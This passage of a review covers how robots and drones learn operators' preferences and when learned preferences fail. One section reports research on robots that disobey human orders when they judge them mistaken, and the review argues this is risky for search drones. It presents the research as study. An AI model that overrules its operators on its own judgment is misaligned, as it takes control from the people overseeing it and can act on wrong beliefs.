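The robot should therefore ask for a lesson if it expects at least two mugs. If the penalty for a lesson is 200, because the person is new to teaching, the robot should ask only if it expects at least four. If the penalty is 50, the options are equally good for a single mug, and all the methods in the researchers' simplest simulation did equally well.

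The planner also decides whether to ask about preferences, such as whether to hold a mug by its rim or its handle and which bin to put it in. It calculates the expected cost of the best plan after each possible answer, and asks only if the expected saving exceeds the cost of the question, so it doesn't ask about an object it plans to leave to the person. COIL also keeps a tally of successful and failed lessons, like the tally in the Beta model of trust, so it stops asking for lessons that don't work.

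The researchers tried COIL with a real robot arm beside a conveyor belt, in five runs of 20 objects. They compared it with a planner that also weighs up lessons but asks about preferences whenever it is less than 80% sure. These are the averages for the four runs in which teaching worked:

| Per 20 objects | COIL | Comparison planner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lessons | 1 | 2 |
| Questions about preferences | 1.5 | 14 |
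| Objects left to the person | 12.25 | 9.75 |
| Total cost | 870 | 1,075 |

In the fifth run, the robot couldn't learn to pick up a white mug, possibly because the mug's shiny surface caused camera errors. COIL stopped requesting lessons after the first one and assigned 19 of the 20 objects to the person, while the comparison planner kept requesting the same lesson.

COIL's lower total depends heavily on the 20-point penalty for each question. The person handled more objects with COIL, and most of the difference in points came from COIL asking 12.5 fewer questions. Without that penalty, the same counts would give totals of 840 points for COIL and 795 for the rival method. A worker who can say "that one goes in the blue bin" without looking up might well prefer the rival method.

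The experiments had no human workers, so they could not measure how much a question burdens one. The researchers chose the cost values with some guidance from earlier studies, and a pretrained program taught the robot. COIL also requires advance information about which objects are coming and assumes that preferences never change. The experiments show that planning ahead reduces a cost specified by the designer. Testing whether it reduces people's workload would require an experiment with human participants and a NASA-TLX questionnaire.

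### Learning one worker's habits

A worker who repeats a job also gives the robot information without answering anything. Cuellar, Hagenow and Shah (2026), in *Multi-Cycle Spatio-Temporal Adaptation in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe a system called RAPIDDS that learns how long a particular person takes over each step and where they move while doing it. After each round, it updates both estimates and plans the next round to minimise

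total time + γ × closeness to the person + λ × lack of variety

The last term makes the robot try different ways of dividing the work in early rounds, so it can see the person do a range of steps. In the simulations, this term dropped to zero halfway through.

In the main test, a person loosened a vice and clamped a workpiece in it while a robot arm mixed paint from trays on the left and right. Someone who clamps with their left hand gets in the robot's way if it reaches for the left tray at the same time. The robot must choose its first tray before it can see which hand the person will use, so reacting doesn't help. After a few rounds with a left-hander, RAPIDDS learns to visit the left tray first, while the person is still busy with the vice. It also learns whether the person or the robot should do the final brushing, based on the person's speed.

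Thirty-two people each did seven rounds with four versions of the system. One version learned both movement and timing, two each learned only one of these, and one didn't adapt. The researchers compared the first round with the average of the last three. Learning people's movements significantly reduced the closeness penalty, and learning their timing significantly reduced the time penalty. People ranked the versions that learned their movements higher and were less likely to say that the robot got in their way.

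However, the researchers had taught participants their habits. They told half to clamp with the left hand and half with the right, and trained half to brush quickly and half slowly. Participants practised until they were consistent, usually for five to eight rounds. These fixed habits made it easy to check what the robot had learned, but real workers get tired, change hands and adjust to the robot.

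RAPIDDS also doesn't learn the preference that matters most here, which is how much time to give up for more distance. A weight, γ, sets this trade-off, much like the drone's *w*, and the designers fixed its value. In demonstrations with a γ of 12, the robot risked getting in the way until it had learned the person's habits. At 25 it took slower, wider paths, and at 85 it stopped and waited. Cuellar and colleagues noticed that some participants seemed more comfortable than others with the robot close by. An obvious improvement would be to ask each worker a few questions about distance before the first shift.

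A robot can't always repeat a task with a person to learn their preferences, even when they work side by side. In *Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty* (Mahmud, Li and Wang, 2025), a robot and a person carry an object past obstacles together. The robot leads at first and estimates at each step how likely the person is to prefer another route. These estimates add up to a "stubbornness" score, and once the score passes a threshold, the robot follows the person for the rest of the trip. Twenty people gave feedback for the model, but the improvement in performance was measured in simulations.

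### A go-between for feedback

Some people know what they want from a robot but not what it can do. *Pack It My Way* (Kotapati, Gao and Lin, September 2026) tested two ways for such people to correct a robot. Twelve participants each played a resident whose belongings a robot arm was packing. They could explain a correction to a human expert, who steered the arm by remote control, or give a single spoken instruction to a voice agent. The agent was a simple program that matched keywords to positions, without a language model.

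Participants corrected the robot on three kinds of placement: placing a soft object to protect a fragile one from a heavy one, packing a group of objects tightly or loosely, and placing an object with another it belonged with. The robot stored each correction as a direction and distance from another object. The researchers then rearranged the box, and the robot placed the object again without help.

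People used significantly fewer words with the voice agent than with the expert when correcting protection and grouping, and mostly kept to ten words or fewer. The study's design encouraged this, because participants had a card listing the agent's accepted phrases and could speak to it only once per correction, whereas they could talk to the expert throughout. Longer instructions were not associated with better packing.

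The corrected placements for tight packing and grouping were about equally good with the voice agent and the expert, within a margin of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. The study could not establish this for protection. After the rearrangement, grouping got significantly worse with the voice agent but not with the expert. "Group it with Object 2" means that the two objects belong together, but a stored rule such as "3 cm to the right" loses that meaning.

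The results for tight packing are hard to interpret. The score depends on the area of the triangle formed by the three objects' centres, which is zero whenever the centres are in a line, even if there are wide gaps between the objects. The score also doesn't depend on whether the participant had asked for tight or loose packing.

Eight of the 12 participants found the human expert and the voice agent equally easy to use. Five thought the expert was more reliable, three chose the agent, and four saw no difference. A five-to-three split in such a small group is very weak evidence that people trust the agent less. Participants were also significantly more satisfied with what the robot had learned about protection when they had used the agent, which suggests the opposite. Kotapati and colleagues recommend that the agent state its interpretation and let the resident correct it before the arm moves.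 This seems right, particularly because the agent replaces a person who could have asked the resident what they meant.

### Why some robots need less feedback

The conditions in these studies differ as much as the methods.

| | Time to give feedback | Repetition | Cost of a mistake | People involved | Who gave feedback in the tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search drone (RINAO) | Minutes, with a search waiting | Little | Hours lost in the wrong place | One operator in a larger team | 10 experts, one scenario, no flight |
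| Marine survey | As long as planning takes | Some | A damaged or lost vehicle | One scientist | People following set goals, one lake |
| Conveyor (COIL) | Moments between objects | High | A dropped or misplaced object | One worker | A program |
| Painting (RAPIDDS) | None needed | High | A collision with the worker | One worker within reach | 32 people with taught habits |
| Packing | One correction per task | One rearrangement | A broken belonging | A resident and sometimes an expert | 12 people in one laboratory |

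A robot can learn from little feedback when its designers have already given it the right features. RINAO's experts could shape a whole search with a few taps because the software had the locations of the trails. But the experts also cared about peaks and ridges, which were not among its features, and it could not learn to recognize a ridge from any number of taps on one. The packing robot had the same problem on a smaller scale, since it had no way to store the fact that one item belongs with another.

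Repetition also helps by giving the robot more chances to use what it has learned. In the mug example, the lesson has saved at least as much effort as it took by the time the robot handles the second mug. A rescuer who flies a few searches a year has much less to gain from teaching a drone personal preferences, and the priorities from the last search may be wrong for the next. RINAO doesn't carry preferences over when the operator's inputs change. Ray and colleagues suggest that it could still learn what each operator means by "near" or "far", which is more likely to stay the same from one mission to the next.

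A robot can learn by experimenting only if its mistakes do little harm. RAPIDDS deliberately tries less efficient plans at first, which slows a painting team for a few rounds. A search drone can't risk searching the wrong valley, so it should show the operator what it has learned before acting on it, as RINAO does with its map and the marine planner does with its proposed route. The operator can then correct the map or route. By contrast, the robot in the CSIRO exploration study had to ask for help while it was already under way.

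All of these robots also learned from one person's wishes at a time. That is realistic for a conveyor with one worker, but a home may have several residents who disagree about the packing, and a search has a leader and other teams. RINAO's operator can mark where another team is searching, but the software can't distinguish the operator's own preference from an order by the search leader, even though only the preference might be worth remembering for the next search.

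## Do learned preferences improve results, and when should they be overruled?

A search drone that has learned its operator's preferences may still take just as long to find a lost hiker. Studies of preference learning often merge three outcomes: whether the operator likes working with the machine, whether the machine predicts the operator's choices, and whether the team does the task better. Researchers measure liking with questionnaires, prediction accuracy by comparing predictions with choices, and performance with results such as search time.

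Prediction accuracy, operator trust and team performance can each improve without the others. A drone could correctly predict every time that its operator will start with the north bank, without the team finding anyone sooner. In the threat-search experiment by Bhat and colleagues, people trusted the software much more when it adopted their preferences, but their performance did not improve significantly.

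Performance is also hard to score when the preference is itself a trade-off. Agbeyibor and colleagues, for example, combined damage and time into one score. Researchers can avoid the problem by reporting each result separately.

### Liking and scoring in a card game

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña et al., 2021) measured how much people liked a software partner separately from how well the team performed. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see their partner's cards but not their own and can give only a few hints. The 29 participants played three games with each of two software partners, without knowing which was which. SmartBot followed rules its programmer wrote. Other-Play had learned the game by trial and error, using a method designed for playing with unfamiliar partners.

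Scores with SmartBot and Other-Play did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more and found it easier to understand. Experienced players rated Other-Play much lower than novices did, while both groups rated SmartBot about the same. Three people reached 24 points out of 25 in a game with Other-Play, yet all three preferred SmartBot as strongly as the rating scale allowed. One of them had scored 70 points in total with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot.

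Software that trains with other software can develop conventions that people can't guess. Some versions of Other-Play, for example, use a hint about colour to tell the partner to discard a particular card. The software can also miss what people mean. One participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

Other-Play does not learn its human partner's preferences, so this was not a test of preference learning. The result is also dated. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) repeated the study with 241 people and a wider range of partners, and people rated some of the learned partners above rule-based ones. The team's score still only weakly predicted which partners people liked.

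### Partners that make room for people

Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, studied what people like in a software partner. In their experiment, 287 people worked with software partners to catch moving targets. Each person tried two of five partners, chose a favourite, and then repeated this with a different number of targets on the screen.

| What the partner does | Chosen when targets were scarce | Chosen when targets were plentiful |
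| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores what the person is doing | 20% | 23% |
| Leaves alone any target the person is heading for | 65% | 62% |
| Does this and stays in the other half of the screen | 49% | 68% |
| Does this and pauses before each new target | 50% | 54% |
| Does this and goes for low-value targets | 67% | 44% |

Teams scored very little lower, if at all, when the software partner left people's targets alone. When targets were scarce, the partner that ignored people produced the best team score, but the one that left their targets alone came close. When targets were plentiful, the Team with the latter partner scored slightly higher, though not significantly. People also disliked being far outscored by the software, and this affected their choice of partner more than the number of points they or the software scored.

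The researchers wrote all five rules, so none of these partners learned anything. But the favourite changed with the number of targets, which is a problem for any machine that stores only one preference per person.

More recent learned partners have raised scores and been popular with people. In a 2025 experiment with 119 people, reported in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, teams scored higher with a partner that adapted to its teammate's strategy than with either of two alternatives, and people rated it above one of them for trust and fluency. In *CooT* (2025), half of the 36 participants chose a partner that adapts during play as their favourite. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) reports higher scores without substantially worse ratings of the software as a teammate.

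Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, built a software partner for a cooking game in which players often lose sight of each other. It continually estimates where the person is and what they will do next. It had the highest average score of the methods compared in three games, and tests with people in the cooking game gave further evidence that it can work with unfamiliar partners.

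These are good results, but in each experiment the team was trying to raise a score, and the software adapted to how people pursued it. A drone that learns its operator's *w* adapts instead to what the operator wants. The game experiments support predicting what a teammate will do, but they provide little evidence that adopting a teammate's priorities improves results.

### When the person won't adapt

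In *Incorporating Human Flexibility through Reward Preferences in Human-AI Teaming*, Bhambri, Verma and colleagues (2023) studied preference queries for tasks that a person and a machine perform together, so each clip shows both of them acting. The person's answer depends partly on which strategies they are willing to carry out, which the researchers call human flexibility.

They first had 20 people make soup in a kitchen game with a software helper. In one version, people chose their own strategy as they went along. Of the six who took a bowl from the station where the helper passed things, only two finished the soup. All ten who ignored the station and fetched their own bowl finished. In the other version, people followed a strategy fixed beforehand, and everyone finished. They took 46 seconds on average, compared with 93 when they had to choose, and reported less frustration and mental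 effort. Some of that saving must come from having fewer decisions to make, whatever the helper did.

The learning experiments used simulated people. In one, the software's car had to overtake the person's car and merge back into its lane. In another, the person and the software each controlled some of the joints of a running robot. Three existing learning methods did best when the person always used one strategy and the software could see all of that person's actions. The methods did worse when the person switched between three strategies, especially with the shared robot. Performance fell sharply when the software could no longer see the person's actions and used random ones instead.

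A more flexible person was harder to work with partly because Bhambri and colleagues required the software to suit every strategy the person might use. Flexibility should help if the person is willing to follow whichever strategy the software handles best, but they mention this alternative without testing it. Random actions are also a very crude substitute for a person, so a machine with even a rough model of its partner would probably do better.

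The search team should agree on a routine before take-off. If the operator always checks images at the end of each leg, the drone has to learn one way of working instead of three.

### A false fear of risk

A drone can learn the wrong preferences even from a cooperative, consistent operator if its reward function has no term for what the operator cares about. This is a form of misspecification. For example, an operator might keep the drone out of a side valley because the radio link drops there, but the drone's reward function includes only time and risk.

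Suppose the valley route has a time of 1.0 and a risk of 3, and the detour has a time of 1.4 and a risk of 1, as with routes A and B earlier. The operator is the hasty type and would take the valley if the radio worked. But losing the link subtracts three points from the valley's reward, lowering it from −6.5 to −9.5. The detour's reward is −7.5, so the operator takes it 88% of the time. This matches the behavior of someone who gives up time to avoid risk, so each detour multiplies the drone's odds for "cautious" by 2.7. After ten detours, the odds are about 22,000 to 1.

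The drone will now fly slowly over open meadows where the radio works perfectly. It has also learned nothing about radio, so it will enter the next valley if it is quick to cross and free of branches, even if there is no signal.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) explains that a robot that tracks its uncertainty can still learn the wrong thing, because it works out which of the available explanations for a person's behaviour is most likely even when none of them is right. The paper proposes that the robot estimate how well its best explanation fits the behaviour, and learn less when the fit is poor.

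An earlier version, *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), gives the example of a woman who pushes a robot arm because she wants it further from her body. The robot's objective has a term for the arm's distance from the table but none for its distance from her. An ordinary learner would infer that she wants the arm nearer the table. The cautious learner finds that a preference about the table explains her push poorly, so it leaves its weights unchanged. In a study with people and a real arm, this reduced unintended learning.

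The remedy would miss the radio problem at first, because caution also explains the detours. To detect the problem, the drone needs to see the operator choose differently where the times and risks are the same as in the valley. Suppose the operator always takes the fast, risky route over open ground. A cautious operator would make that pair of choices about 20% of the time, as would a hasty one, while someone tossing a coin would make it 25% of the time. After ten such pairs, the choices are 11 times as likely under coin-tossing as under either type. At that point the drone should stop adjusting its weights and look for what is different about the valley.

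### Stress, shift changes and copied habits

Even when a drone's reward function has all the right terms, the drone can learn a weight that does not apply in flight. Before take-off, an operator may say that avoiding one percentage point of crash risk is worth four hectares, then fly at dusk as if it were worth one. The change may be panic or a sensible response to fading light. Including daylight in the reward function lets the drone learn the sensible part of the change. For the rest, the drone can do as it does with takeovers, obeying at once but leaving the saved weight unchanged until the debrief. Rehearsing with a realistic workload would also help, since people answering questions at a desk are under little stress.

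When shifts change, the drone may apply the previous operator's learned preferences to the new one. If the morning operator chose route B ten more times than route A, the drone's model starts the afternoon with a probability of almost 100% that its operator is cautious. A hasty replacement chooses A only 73% of the time, so it would take about 22 of their choices to bring the model back to even odds. The best solution is to store preferences by operator instead of by drone. For an operator with no recorded choices, the model should start from a prior based on many operators.

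A machine that copies an operator's habits can also reinforce them. Suppose a drone suggests starting at the north bank because its operator usually does. A busy operator might accept 95% of the suggestions they agree with and 80% of those they don't. Ten acceptances should then raise the odds that the operator really prefers the north bank about sixfold. If the software instead treated each acceptance as a free choice and multiplied the odds by 2.7 each time, they would rise 22,000-fold.

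Operators may not object, either. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) had 1,000 people talk to AI assistants. Participants preferred assistants that shared their opinions and found them more trustworthy and competent. The researchers had assigned these chat assistants their opinions, so the result is only indirect evidence about drones. Still, designers should give accepted suggestions very little weight and sometimes offer two plans without recommending either. They should also check the habit against where past searches found people.

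Finally, the drone may rely too heavily on learned preferences in conditions where it has received no feedback. A weighted sum penalizes a rise in risk from 6 to 7 as much as a rise from 1 to 2, even if the operator has never faced a risk above 3. The drone should record the range of weather, light and risk in which it received feedback. Outside that range, it should return to the designers' default and ask the operator.

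### Should the machine ever disobey?

In several of these cases, the safe response is to obey the operator and postpone the learning. But a machine that always obeys gives up any autonomy advantage, which Milli and colleagues define as the extra reward a machine earns, on average, compared with following every order. The advantage is zero whenever the machine follows an order, so it can earn more only by sometimes disobeying.

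Because people make mistakes, a robot can sometimes serve a person better by disobeying. It can estimate what the person wants from all their past orders, then disobey an order that doesn't fit. Milli and colleagues prove that this robot does at least as well on average as an obedient one, provided its model of the person is correct and its decisions don't affect each other. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot eventually gains over an obedient one, though it also learns more slowly because the orders are less informative.

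In the route example, an operator orders the less suitable route 27% of the time, which loses one point each time. A drone that always obeys therefore loses an average of 0.27 points per flight. A drone that correctly identifies the operator's type and acts on it loses nothing, but if it mistakes a hasty operator for a cautious one, it flies route B every time and loses a full point per flight. Overruling the operator improves the score only if the drone is right about the operator's type more than 73% of the time. The drone's own confidence can't establish that, since the drone in the radio example was almost certain but completely wrong.

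The simulations by Milli and colleagues show the same danger. Robots whose models left out some of the features people cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than robots that followed every order. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than they needed to be, but still did better than robots that followed every order. A designer who is unsure whether radio coverage matters should therefore include it in the model.

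They also devised a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first several orders, even when its estimates favor a different action. For each order, it finds the weights that best explain that order alone, then checks whether those weights would have led it to the same action. If the robot has the right features, they almost always should. Suppose the operator can choose between three routes with times of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 and risks of 1, 2 and 3. No weights on time and risk can make the middle route the single best one, so an operator who orders it has either made a mistake or cares about something else. If the weights often fail to reproduce the orders, the robot stops using its estimates and just obeys. In simulations with ten orders for the test, robots with missing features did better with the test than without it, and robots with the right features did just as well either way.

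The radio example would pass this test because a high weight on risk explains each detour. The simulated people also followed the formula the robots assumed, apart from the missing features, and no real operator took part.

Disobeying an order is sometimes easy to defend. Milli and colleagues point out that a car going too fast in snow should yield when its owner takes over, but should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident. The case for disobedience is much weaker for a search drone, because an order may rest on information the drone lacks or on authority that its reward function leaves out. Learned preferences are most useful for choices the operator has not made. Asking about a doubtful order, as with the commander who seemed to confuse east with west, provides much of the benefit of disobeying without the danger.

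### Limits, tests and settings

Some limits, such as the drone's minimum distance from the rescue helicopter or a car's speed limit, should hold whether the machine follows instructions or infers what the operator wants. A safety filter enforces these limits by checking each action before the machine carries it out.

*Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard et al., 2025) tested a safety filter with 83 people in a realistic racing simulator. For any action the driver might take, a neural network estimates the smallest safety margin the car would have from then on if it drove as safely as possible. If this margin is negative, the car could no longer avoid crashing or leaving the track after that action. The filter picks the action closest to the driver's own that keeps the margin from shrinking too fast. A conventional filter waits until the margin reaches zero, then takes over completely.

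The new filter made driving safer and more satisfying than having no help, and drivers felt no less in control. Drivers felt more comfortable and more in control with it than with the conventional filter, and the car was at least as safe. The filter restrained human drivers, but a designer could also place it after a preference learner to block unsafe actions whatever the value of *w*. However, the network's estimates can be wrong, and the barrier method that Agbeyibor and colleagues tested failed where danger zones overlapped. A filter should therefore warn the operator when it can't find a safe action.

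A second safeguard is to test what the machine has learned before relying on it. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) looks for the fewest questions needed to check whether a robot's behaviour is close enough to the best possible by the person's own standard. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024) compares this kind of check to a driver's test, and also describes eight sanity checks for hand-written reward functions for self-driving cars.

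Suppose the drone has concluded that *w* is between 4 and 6. Two questions can check this:

1. Would the operator rather search 12 hectares with a 2% chance of a crash, or 6 hectares with a 0.5% chance? Anyone whose *w* is above 4 should choose the second.
2. Would they rather search 12 hectares with a 2% chance, or 3 hectares with a 0.5% chance? Anyone whose *w* is below 6 should choose the first.

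This would also expose the false fear of risk. The questions don't involve the radio, so a hasty operator would choose the 12 hectares both times, which would show that the drone's estimate was wrong, though not why. Because people make mistakes, a real test would need to repeat each question in different forms. *Value Alignment Verification* covers small grid worlds and tasks with continuous movement, and the next step is to try its methods on working operators.

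Designers can also let people see and change the settings. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) tested this with 116 people in a kitchen game. During training, the software received random settings that encouraged or discouraged jobs such as delivering dishes, so it learned to follow any combination. People then played with three versions: one with settings they could change, one with settings they could only see, and one with hidden settings.

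At equal scores, people found the partner more predictable when they could see its settings, whether or not they could change them. When they could change them, they also found the partner more effective and enjoyable, and they were most likely to choose this version for a final round. They were also more bothered when a partner strayed from settings they had picked themselves. Porsche's drivers complained similarly when their car did not follow the speed on its display.

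Control over the settings did not always help the team. In three of the five kitchens, people tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, even though other settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez think participants wanted a partner they could predict. For an operator with a backlog of images, predictability may be worth a few lost points because the drone would need less checking. Participants chose the settings themselves, so the experiment did not test whether people can spot and correct a weight that the software has learned wrongly. A drone could show its weight as a sentence, such as "I will give up about five hectares to cut the crash risk by one percentage point", with a slider beside it to adjust it.

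To correct a weight properly, the team needs a record of who gave each piece of feedback, when, in what conditions, and how much it changed the weight. If the operator later explains that ten detours were about the radio, the drone can divide its odds by 2.7 ten times and return to where it started. A neural reward model is harder to repair, because engineers would have to retrain it without those choices. The record would also help at a shift change or after a crash, when people need to know whose preference the drone was following. The idea follows from the arithmetic of reward learning, but it still needs a trial with operators, who would need time to read the record.
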